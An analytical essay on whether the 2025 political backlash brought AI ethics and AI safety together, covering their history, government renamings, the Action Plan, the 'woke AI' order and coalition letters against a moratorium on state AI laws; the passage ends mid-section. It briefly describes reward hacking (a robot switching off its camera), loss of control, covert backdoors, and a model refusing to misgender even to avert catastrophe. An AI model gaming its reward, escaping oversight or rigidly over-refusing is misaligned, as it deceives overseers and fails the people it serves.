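# Did the political backlash of 2025 unite or divide AI ethics and AI safety?

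## AI ethics, AI safety and their quarrel before 2025

AI ethics researchers study accountability and the harms, such as bias, that AI systems already cause. AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI under human control and prevent catastrophic failure or misuse. People in both fields distrust companies that rush to build AI, but in the early 2020s members of each field accused the other of working on the wrong problems. From early 2025, US officials attacked work in both fields as censorship, ideology or an obstacle to American competitiveness. Whether these attacks united the two fields depends partly on how divided they were beforehand.

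### What each field studies

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces both fields to older scholarship on technology and places their formation in the mid-2010s, when organisations began to put AI systems into practical use. AI ethics gained momentum because some of those systems did visible harm. Its two main venues, both dating from 2018, are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Its researchers, among them computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists, work in universities, in company teams and in small institutes such as the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in December 2021. One typical question is what a loan applicant turned down by a bank's software could change to get a different answer, and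 to whom she could complain.

AI safety began with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more capable than people might escape human control and end human life. This is the central case of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes how a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this worry into an engineering agenda with five problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the job. The standard example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so may learn to switch off its camera. A typical question in AI safety is therefore how to train a system on a score that it will not learn to cheat. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to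 work out how to do the most good with limited resources, heavily influenced the field.

AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its newest work comes out as preprints and blog posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) therefore gathered part of their sample for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The field's institutions include AI companies (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic), independent non-profits, and university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

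The fields also differ over what causes failures. In Roytburg and Miller's sketch, safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to blame a social system whose existing inequities the software absorbs and spreads. If a hiring program favours men, someone trained in AI safety might ask what the training rewarded and how to correct it. Someone trained in AI ethics might ask whose past decisions the program learned from, who chose to deploy it, and whether the firm should use it at all.

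Neither label fits very well. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, call "safety" a misleading name if it covers only extinction, since a biased policing tool is a safety problem for the person it wrongly flags. "Ethics" is misleading too, because concern for future generations is itself an ethical position. The two camps overlap, disagree internally and leave out plenty of people. They also agree on more than their reputations suggest. Bristow and colleagues note that both camps believe technology companies do not usually take responsibility seriously, and that they support many of the same policies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise found researchers in both fields working on opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, though they usually approached these problems differently.

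### Research communities and advocacy groups

Newspapers often use "AI safety" or "AI ethics" for both research communities, which produce papers, and advocacy groups, which lobby or campaign. This causes trouble because an advocacy group can sign a letter about a concern this week, while researchers will go on studying that concern in the same way for years.

The Future of Life Institute is the best-known campaigner on the safety side. It describes itself in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) as the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, and it writes open letters and policy recommendations. On the ethics side, the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, campaigns against discriminatory uses of face recognition. Civil rights organisations, most of whose staff have never submitted a paper to FAccT, also lobby on AI as one subject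 among many.

Some organizations do both research and advocacy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the San Francisco non-profit's mission as research, field-building and advocacy. DAIR, a research institute, also publishes statements calling for regulation. It makes sense to classify each of their activities separately, counting a study as research and a letter to Congress as advocacy, whoever wrote it. A letter from forty campaign groups is therefore evidence about campaign groups, and does not show whether anyone at FAccT has started working with anyone at an AI safety lab.

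### The quarrel, 2021 to 2023

One paper figures on both sides of the best-known exchange between the two fields, though it was about language models, not AI safety. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, presented at the FAccT conference, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models, programs that learn to predict text, could be too big. They cited an estimate that one training procedure for a translation model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about five tonnes a year for the average person. They argued that text scraped from the internet over-represents dominant views, including racist and misogynist ones, and that developers should collect only as much as they can document. They also warned that readers tend to mistake fluent output for understanding. Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, had left the company in December 2020 amid a dispute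 over the paper.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in late March, cited the paper by Bender and colleagues two years after it appeared. The citation supported the claim that AI could pose profound risks to humanity, and the same note cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. They also wanted dedicated regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public funding for technical safety research. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Elon Musk both signed, and the institute had counted 27,565 signatures by early May.

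The researchers who wrote the paper objected within days, in a reply published by DAIR (2023) on 31 March. They listed what the letter left out: the exploitation of workers and mass copying of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harm. They supported some of the letter's recommendations, particularly watermarking, and agreed that unelected technology executives should not settle such matters. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, complained that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant and said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

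On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, which called for the world to make reducing the danger of human extinction from AI a "global priority", as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned immediate risks such as misinformation and malicious use in the accompanying press release, but these were not in the statement itself. Critics in AI ethics who already thought that talk of extinction suited the companies could now point to the chief executives' signatures.

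By then, AI ethics researchers held that speculation about future catastrophe drew attention and money away from people whom AI systems were already hurting. AI safety researchers held that their critics dismissed the danger of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the research community of 2023 as "highly fractured", with opposing researchers arguing on social media, at conferences and in preprints, and making public wagers against each other.

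Many researchers in both fields took no part in this public argument. The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also included Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who later co-wrote the study of the divide with Gyevnár.

### Four modes of engagement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh offer terms for classifying episodes like these, based on how directly people in one field engage with the other field's positions and how far they combine the concerns of both. Together, the two measures give four modes.

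| Mode | Takes on the other field's positions | Combines the two fields' concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No |
| Disengagement | No | No |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Little | Yes, side by side |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes |

Radical confrontation is an active effort to discredit the other side. The passage on longtermism in DAIR's reply is an almost pure example, but the passage on watermarking is not, so a single document can fall under more than one mode. Confrontation is useful for showing which assumptions people really disagree about and whose evidence counts as authoritative. It can also become abusive, as when critics accuse the founders of AI safety of malice or dismiss ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers".

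Disengagement is a refusal to deal with the disagreement. An example would be writing a paper on protecting image classifiers from tampered inputs without asking which people the classifier misidentifies. Disengaging lets researchers avoid a divisive argument and may keep their funding clear of political fights. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as deliberate, but the scores they use to sort papers cannot distinguish a refusal from a paper that had no occasion to mention the other field. This matters a good deal because they classify the great majority of the papers in their sample as disengaged.

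In compartmentalized coexistence, people share a platform but don't engage with each other's arguments. The pause letter is a fair example. It cites *Stochastic Parrots* in a footnote and includes watermarking among its demands, but doesn't address Bender and colleagues' argument. Another example would be a conference with separate panels on fairness and alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) and no conversation between them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh grant that coexistence lets rival groups form broad coalitions and show regulators a united front without first settling their differences. One would therefore expect coexistence when an outside threat affects both fields, and a joint letter to lawmakers would not by itself show anything stronger.

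Critical bridging requires people to map their disagreements openly and still build something together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found papers that apply a safety technique, such as training a model to predict which answers people prefer, to the ethical question of whose preferences should count. They also cite the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as a sign that bridging is under way. Bo and colleagues recruited researchers for their 2026 survey mainly through its conference because, unlike FAccT and AIES, it draws a substantial group of technical safety researchers. Shared attendance doesn't establish bridging, however, since the two fields could attend the same conference while merely coexisting.

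Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not rank the modes in general and allow that each may suit some situation. But they argue for bridging wherever the fields share a research problem, so the scheme's creators have a stake in the outcome.

### What would count as coming together

Five kinds of evidence would show that the backlash brought the fields closer, and some involve much more effort or sacrifice by the people concerned than others.

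Joint statements are the easiest form of cooperation, and they were possible before 2025. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter included Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation devoted to the control problem, and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. A new joint statement is therefore weak evidence that the backlash united the two fields, unless it carries the names of people or groups who stayed away in 2023 or its signatories ask for things they had not asked for before.

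A lasting coalition is a stricter test. It would require the same groups to do more than sign one letter in each emergency. They would have to act together again, on another bill or before another legislature, and preferably after the threat that first brought them together had passed.

Shared money means that one funder supports both kinds of work as a single programme, or that groups from both sides pool their money. A foundation that makes separate grants to each camp has not brought them together, however large the grants.

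Joint research could be measured by who writes papers with whom and by whether more of those papers fall under critical bridging. Timing makes this difficult, because a collaboration that began in the spring of 2025 might not reach a conference until 2026 or later, and work already in progress in January 2025 was not a response to the backlash.

The hardest test is whether each side defends the other's concerns when dropping them would save effort or win a concession. An AI safety group would pass if it fought to keep a law against discriminatory hiring software, even though the law did nothing about catastrophic risk. So would a civil rights group that held out for rules on losing control of advanced AI after lawmakers had met its own demands.

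## What officials attacked in each field, and what they kept

In early 2025, US officials attacked both AI ethics and AI safety, but they had different complaints about each. By the summer they had kept much of the work that AI safety researchers want governments to do, while dropping work on discrimination. An outside threat has to threaten both fields to push them together, and at first this one seemed to. Officials complained about safety and bias in the same speeches, and in March a single instruction to government scientists removed the vocabulary of both fields.

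### Three charges in one speech

Vice President JD Vance set out the American position on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He told the leaders there that his subject was "AI opportunity" rather than safety, which an earlier summit was named after. The transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), contains three separate charges that are easy to confuse.

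He first argued that caution sacrifices too much. Countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, he said, not "by hand-wringing about safety". He compared AI with the steam engine and warned that overregulation would deter the people who have to take the risks. The strongest version of this argument is that caution does uncounted harm by preventing or delaying benefits, as when a rule holds up a better diagnostic tool and patients suffer for it.

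Vance named safety in his phrase about hand-wringing, but his examples were two EU laws that have little to do with keeping control of advanced AI. He complained that the Digital Services Act polices "so-called misinformation" on online platforms, and that complying with the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, was so expensive for small firms that some had simply blocked European users. Both laws deal with present harms, which are the concern of AI ethics, so his criticism applied to both fields.

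Vance next charged that safety rules protect the companies that ask for them. He said the people demanding the most aggressive regulation very often already have "an incumbent advantage in the market", and that governments should ask whom such a rule would benefit. The argument is serious because a company with hundreds of millions of customers can spread the cost of lawyers and audits across all of them and a startup can't, so the same rule may entrench the larger company.

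This charge falls mainly on AI safety, since the heads of three leading AI companies had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Critics in AI ethics are also suspicious of the companies' motives, though the researchers at DAIR wanted governments to regulate the companies more and Vance wanted them to regulate less. Still, someone in AI ethics could agree with the diagnosis in this part of the speech, which would make it harder for the two fields to unite.

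Finally, he accused governments, businesses and non-profits of using AI to advance "ahistorical social agendas". He cited image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias and would never restrict free speech. He supported stopping predators from reaching children online, but not stopping adults from reading opinions that the government considers misinformation. The accusation about social agendas applies to AI ethics and hardly at all to research on reward hacking.

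Near the end, Vance added that none of this meant "that all concerns about safety go out the window". He had already promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He also promised American workers a say in major policy decisions, but he offered no such reassurance to people worried about discrimination.

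Supporters could hear all this as a single argument. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, welcomed the speech as a rejection of "European-style, risk-averse, speech-limiting" regulation, a phrase that combines the complaints about caution and censorship. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) treated the speech mainly as a dispute between governments. The differences between the complaints became clearer once officials had to decide which work to stop.

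### What governments changed in 2025

Britain acted first. On 14 February, three days after Vance spoke, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the name of the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, to the AI Security Institute. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

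Unlike Vance, Kyle did not call work on bias censorship or ideology. In *AI Security Institute*, his statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better described what the team had always done, and that his department already dealt with discrimination elsewhere, including through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias. He added in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that the change matched what the public would expect of such an institute.

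The word "always" seems to conflict with the institute's founding purpose. LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* reports that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set it up in 2023, wanted it to explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme dangers. Kyle may be right about how the staff spent their time, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said that it had concentrated on security from the start. If so, the renaming changed the institute's remit more than its work. The remit still matters because outsiders could use it to hold the institute to account. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, the main critic was Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on people and society.

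AI safety researchers lost the word "safety" but kept almost everything else. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them, citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report led by Yoshua Bengio. He called the institute critical to understanding those risks. He was describing the loss-of-control problem, in the same statement that moved work on bias elsewhere.

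In the United States, AI safety seemed at first to be in greater danger. The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards and measurement. On 20 February, Fortune (2025) discussed the possible gutting of the institute and noted that this would fit badly with the views of the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's scientists and their AI work at his confirmation hearing. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reported that NIST was preparing to lay off 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers. The institute had lost its director, and the government had left its staff out of the Paris summit.

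In early March 2025, NIST sent a revised research agreement to its consortium of companies, universities and other bodies. According to Biometric Update, NIST told scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, an instruction that affected both fields. NIST had originally asked for members with expertise in "responsible AI" and in methods that treat an AI system and its social setting together. The earlier agreement had also strongly encouraged technical work on models that discriminate by gender, race, age or economic position.

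The revision stemmed from a January 2025 executive order in which Trump told agencies to rid AI of "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas" and to review any policy that might hold back innovation. An official who believed the old agreement taught scientists to look for one political side's idea of unfairness would have seen the revision as a return to neutral measurement.

AI safety lost its label, but scientists could still test under another name whether a model helps people build weapons. AI fairness lost both its label and the work it described, because that work was no longer encouraged.

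How much research stopped is harder to say. Biometric Update, a trade publication, gives only a second-hand account. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reported in April that the campaign against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their partners, which supports the general picture but not the exact wording. NIST has never published records of the consortium's meetings or results, so outsiders cannot compare members' bias research before and after March.

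On 3 June, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Officials usually accused people working on misinformation and bias of censorship, so this was an odd reason to rename a body that tested models for dangerous capabilities. He may have feared that voluntary tests would become mandatory, and that developers would then need government approval before releasing anything.

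The duties he then gave CAISI were mostly about national security. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also check foreign systems for backdoors (hidden means of access) and other covert behaviour. FedScoop, which covers federal government technology, judged that CAISI's main role looked more or less the same as before.

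Officials treated loss of control slightly differently. Evaluators can demonstrate that a model helps someone break into a computer by having it do so in a test, but they can't easily demonstrate that a future model will escape its developers' control. The word "demonstrable" therefore favours misuse over loss of control, the problem that Bostrom and Yudkowsky started with. Lutnick mentioned covert behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems, and he did not mention discrimination.

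### The Action Plan and the "woke AI" order

On 23 July 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, and Trump signed several executive orders, including one on "woke AI". In the plan, the administration told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that helps organisations identify what might go wrong with their systems. According to FedScoop, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

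The same plan contained much that AI safety groups had asked for. MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* lists proposals in the plan that his advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had earlier shared with the administration. They include evaluating models for national security risks, building a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, and research on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and control. Because a lobby group has reason to claim credit, the list is poor evidence that the group influenced the plan, but it is better evidence that people worried about advanced AI could like parts of it.

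On biological weapons, the plan went beyond voluntary measures. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* describes a requirement that all institutions receiving federal research funding order custom DNA only from suppliers that check the requested sequences for danger and verify who the customer is. The government would create ways to enforce this. The administration objected to precautionary regulation but was prepared to impose some where it thought the danger was real.

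*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order published in the Federal Register, lets agencies buy a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, only if its developer has followed two principles. The first, truth-seeking, is that the model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. A supplier can meet the second principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. A supplier that breaks the contract and doesn't fix the breach must pay for the model's removal.

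In the order, Trump named DEI as "one of the most pervasive and destructive" of the ideologies that distort AI. The order's definition of DEI covers false information about race or sex and the manipulation of who appears in a model's pictures. It also covers unconscious bias, systemic racism and intersectionality, which are concepts used in AI ethics. A researcher applying intersectionality, for instance, might check whether a face-recognition system fails black women in a way that separate checks on race and sex would miss. The order does mention discrimination, but as part of DEI. One of its examples is a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but agreed to do so for other races.

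The case for the order is better than the word "woke" suggests. Someone who asks for a picture of the Founding Fathers and gets people of the wrong race or sex has received a false answer, caused by a developer's attempt to correct for bias. Many AI ethics researchers would also call that a failure. The order governs only federal purchases, allows exceptions for national security systems, and states that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately. Trump made a much broader complaint at the Washington AI summit where he signed it: "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Michigan Public, 2025).

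The administration and AI ethics disagree mainly over what an uncorrected model is like. The order treats developers' adjustments as the source of distortion. But if Bender and colleagues were right in 2021 that the training text is already skewed, a model left unadjusted is not neutral. The EFF, a digital rights group, similarly objected that the new policy also targets measures meant to reduce racist and sexist output, a problem developers have struggled with for over a decade. The truth-seeking principle doesn't settle the disagreement, since most questions about bias, such as who should appear in a picture of a surgeon, don't have a single accurate answer the way a question about George Washington does.

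By the end of July, governments had treated the two fields' subjects as follows.

| Act | Discrimination and inequality | Cyberattack and weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK renames its institute, February | Left to other teams in the department | Kept, with a new team on criminal misuse | Kept |
| NIST revises its partners' agreement, March | "Responsible AI" and "AI fairness" struck out | "AI safety" struck out as a phrase | "AI safety" struck out as a phrase |
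| US renames its institute, June | No mention | Kept | No mention |
| US Action Plan, July | References to DEI and misinformation to go | Kept, with screening of DNA orders | Research on interpretability and control |
| "Woke AI" order, July | DEI named as the target | Exceptions possible for national security systems | No mention |

Officials did not divide the subject along the line between AI ethics and AI safety. They kept several present harms on their agenda. British officials put fraud and child sexual abuse near the top of their list, MacKenzie found protection from synthetic media in the American plan, and Vance talked at length about jobs. Synthetic media and the treatment of workers were both on DAIR's list in 2023, so parts of its agenda fared reasonably well, though officials said much less about companies exploiting people. The Americans singled out misinformation and unequal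 treatment by race and sex for attack. Any official judgment about harm in either area is also a political judgment, which probably explains the choice better than any view about present and future risks.

Officials kept more of AI safety than of AI ethics, but not all of it. The security framing protected work on misuse by criminals and hostile states more than work on loss of control, because misuse fitted easily into what security agencies already do and loss of control did not. Loss of control remained as a research topic in one American document and a paragraph of a British minister's statement. The main exception to this uneven treatment was the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress was debating that summer and which would have stopped states from enforcing laws on both hiring software and catastrophic risk.

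### Where the charges merged

Officials sometimes combined the two complaints. In Paris, Vance warned about "massive players looking to use the tech to censor or control users' thoughts" immediately before asking who was demanding regulation. He implied that the companies asking for safety rules were the same ones censoring their users.

The "woke AI" order cites a model that told a user not to misgender another person even if that were necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Officials offered this as proof of ideology. Someone trained in AI safety would probably see a badly specified objective, in which developers had weighted one rule so heavily that the model put it above millions of lives, and both descriptions fit. The order also calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", using a term common in AI safety to attack a central concern of AI ethics.

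Officials accused Anthropic of both fear-mongering and being woke. The AI company has a large safety research programme, and its chief executive had signed the extinction statement. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused it on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Vance had made the same charge against incumbents in general. In February 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company".

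Anthropic's two refusals were over surveillance, an old concern of civil liberties groups and AI ethics, and weapons that choose their own targets, which worry people in both fields. Neither had anything to do with race, sex or the Founding Fathers. "Woke" had come to mean any limit that a company set and an official disliked, and safety researchers could no longer assume that the word was meant for somebody else. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting the same two limits, but they signed as employees of rival companies, so the letter is not evidence that either research community defended Anthropic. The British government had never treated the company as suspect, and Kyle's department had announced a partnership with it on the day he renamed the institute.

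### NIST's consortium in 2026

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. It had grown to more than 280 organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traced the change to a recommendation in the Action Plan and presented it as a further move away from "safety". The renamed consortium would focus on measurement, innovation and the adoption of American AI, and divide its work among six task groups.

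One of the six is the Chemical and Biological Security group, which NIST restarted from the old consortium. Another, the Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations group, has a different purpose from the bias work of 2024. It works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models. NIST is thus working on misinformation for intelligence analysts, although the Action Plan called for removing the topic from NIST's risk framework.

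NIST did not mention discrimination or loss of control in its announcement. But its page inviting new members describes the aim as "a measurement science for super intelligence", which implies that officials now took very capable systems seriously, at least as something to measure. Only a year earlier, the agency had told its partners to stop writing "AI safety".

A civil rights group could still apply, since NIST invited any organisation with relevant technical capabilities and promised to choose among complete applications in the order they arrived. It would most likely fit in the task group on annotation, which is building tools to assess the "risks and impacts" of AI, though the task group's description doesn't specify whose risks those are.

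## The case that they came together: joint letters defending state AI laws

The lists of groups that signed letters against the moratorium are the best evidence that the backlash brought AI ethics and AI safety together. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that mattered to both fields. In 2023 DAIR had accused the people behind the pause letter of ignoring actual harm. In May 2025 it signed a letter with two groups that campaign on the dangers of advanced AI, warning Congress of both algorithmic discrimination and biological weapons. Six weeks later the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Campaigners wrote again when the idea returned that autumn, and again in June 2026, when they used one argument to cover both racist lending and bioweapons.

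### What the moratorium would have stopped

House Republicans put the moratorium into the 2025 budget bill, which Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill, and the House passed it on 22 May. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any rule that limited or regulated AI or "automated decision systems", though states could still have kept their AI laws and passed new ones.

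Supporters of the moratorium wanted a federal standard instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium*. Their worry was reasonable. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A company that sells one product everywhere may have to satisfy laws that define AI differently, which is hardest on small companies. But Congress had no federal standard ready, so the moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them.

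Civil rights groups stood to lose laws that states had already passed. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organisations, pointed to Colorado, Washington and Virginia, which require independent tests or accuracy standards for face recognition. It knew of seven people whom such systems had misidentified, six of them Black. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, a broad law on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring, would also have become unenforceable.

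The coalition worried about the phrase "automated decision systems" because it could cover almost any computer program. If the ban had become law, a state might have sued under its ordinary housing law because a landlord's screening software turned away qualified Black tenants. The software company could then have argued that the state was regulating an automated decision system, which Congress had forbidden.

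AI safety groups stood to lose mostly future laws. California, New York and Illinois had not yet enacted their frontier-safety laws, which require developers of the most advanced models to be open about severe risks. A ban running to 2035 would have covered whatever those states passed next. The ban was so broad that neither side could have saved the laws it cared about by giving up the other's.

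### Who signed in 2025

The fairest way to classify the signatories is by their own work on AI, whatever the letter was about. An organisation counts as equity-side if that work mainly concerns discrimination, civil rights, privacy or surveillance. It counts as safety-side if a central aim is to prevent catastrophic misuse of advanced AI or loss of control over it. Most signatories were trade unions, arts councils, environmental groups and children's charities, which count as neither. An organisation can oppose a bill without signing every letter against it, so a missing name does not show that it supported the bill.

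Two placements are debatable. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) campaigns on many AI issues, but Allison Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) puts it among the groups "focused on AI safety". Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice, is harder to place because it campaigns about chatbots that harm children as well as about rules for the most advanced models. If Encode is not counted as a safety group, there is less convergence in the letters.

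More than 140 organisations signed the letter of 19 May, according to *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*, the announcement by Demand Progress, the campaigning non-profit that organised the letter. The full list is in the copy published by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The signatories included DAIR, the research institute Data & Society, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Leadership Conference from the equity side, and Encode and ARI from the safety side.

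The signatories warned that without state laws, abuses could range from unfair rents and civil rights violations to cyberattacks on infrastructure and the production of biological weapons. This was a change for DAIR from 2023, because it had now signed a letter that warned of present and catastrophic harms together. Encode and ARI endorsed a text largely about hiring, housing, health care and policing.

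The signatories documented only present harms, though: chatbots that held sexual conversations with minors, biased medical decisions, and faked nude images of women and girls. They gave catastrophic misuse half a sentence and did not mention loss of control. Officials had made the same choice when they kept work on weapons but said little about models escaping their developers' control.

The signatories also wrote that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about some provisions. They were referring to the rest of the package, which was the federal budget, and not to the old quarrel between the fields. Still, the remark shows how little signing committed a group to. ARI might want states to make developers report dangerous incidents, while the Leadership Conference might want them to audit face recognition, and each could sign without endorsing the other's law. The civil rights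 groups admitted that they were still debating many of the state bills among themselves. A shared programme would have to consist of positive demands, and the places to look for them are the September 2026 letter to the Senate and the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

In June the Senate's version required states to accept the moratorium if they wanted money from a federal broadband programme. Demand Progress's coalition wrote again on the 25th, calling this "budgetary blackmail" and rejecting any version of the moratorium. Demand Progress's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) was signed by all four equity groups and both safety groups from the May letter. The groups did cooperate again, but most of the text and most of the signatories came from the earlier letter, so signing the second one took each group very little effort.

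The Leadership Conference wrote its own letter that month with more than 50 civil rights and civil society organisations. Neither Encode, ARI, the Future of Life Institute nor any other safety group signed it, and DAIR and Data & Society didn't either. The absence of safety groups doesn't look like a snub, since the Leadership Conference signed alongside Encode and ARI in May and again on 25 June. But its own letter discussed false arrests, tenant screening and people with disabilities losing their benefits, and didn't mention weapons or advanced AI.

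On 30 June Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, joined Encode, ARI and the Young People's Alliance in leading a letter from more than 130 organisations. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, the NAACP and Data & Society, as well as social conservative groups such as the Center for Arizona Policy and the Institute for Family Studies. Few people would have expected this coalition in 2023. The letter defended protections for children and performers but did not mention racial discrimination or biological weapons. The organisers already knew the subject, as Encode had helped lead a child-safety letter from 77 groups in May (Common Sense Media, 2025).

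DAIR and the Future of Life Institute, whose people quarrelled most openly in 2023, still did not sign the same letter. DAIR signed on 19 May and 25 June, and the Future of Life Institute signed on 30 June. No organisation that mainly does AI safety research signed any of these letters. The Center for AI Safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI are all absent. The lists show two ethics research institutes, DAIR and Data & Society, working with safety campaigners, but they don't show safety researchers taking part.

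Demand Progress, an organization outside both fields, did the most to bring the two sides together, by asking for a single thing that everybody already wanted. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this compartmentalized coexistence.

### Who defeated the moratorium

Republicans had enough votes in the Senate to pass the whole budget bill, including the moratorium, without any Democrats. The campaign against the moratorium therefore depended on Republican senators, and most civil rights groups had little influence over them. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* accordingly focuses mainly on the right in its account of the moratorium's defeat.

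Josh Hawley of Missouri was one of the first to call for killing the proposal, and Rand Paul and Ron Johnson also rebelled. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia congresswoman close to Trump's base, said she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it and would otherwise have voted no. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other Republican governors. They wrote that they supported the bill and "American AI dominance", but not a provision that stopped them from protecting their citizens.

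State legislators also opposed the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that her legislature had just passed child-protection laws touching on AI and would not meet again for two years. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* describes another letter, in which 130 Republican state lawmakers, 129 Democrats and one independent asked the Senate to remove the moratorium.

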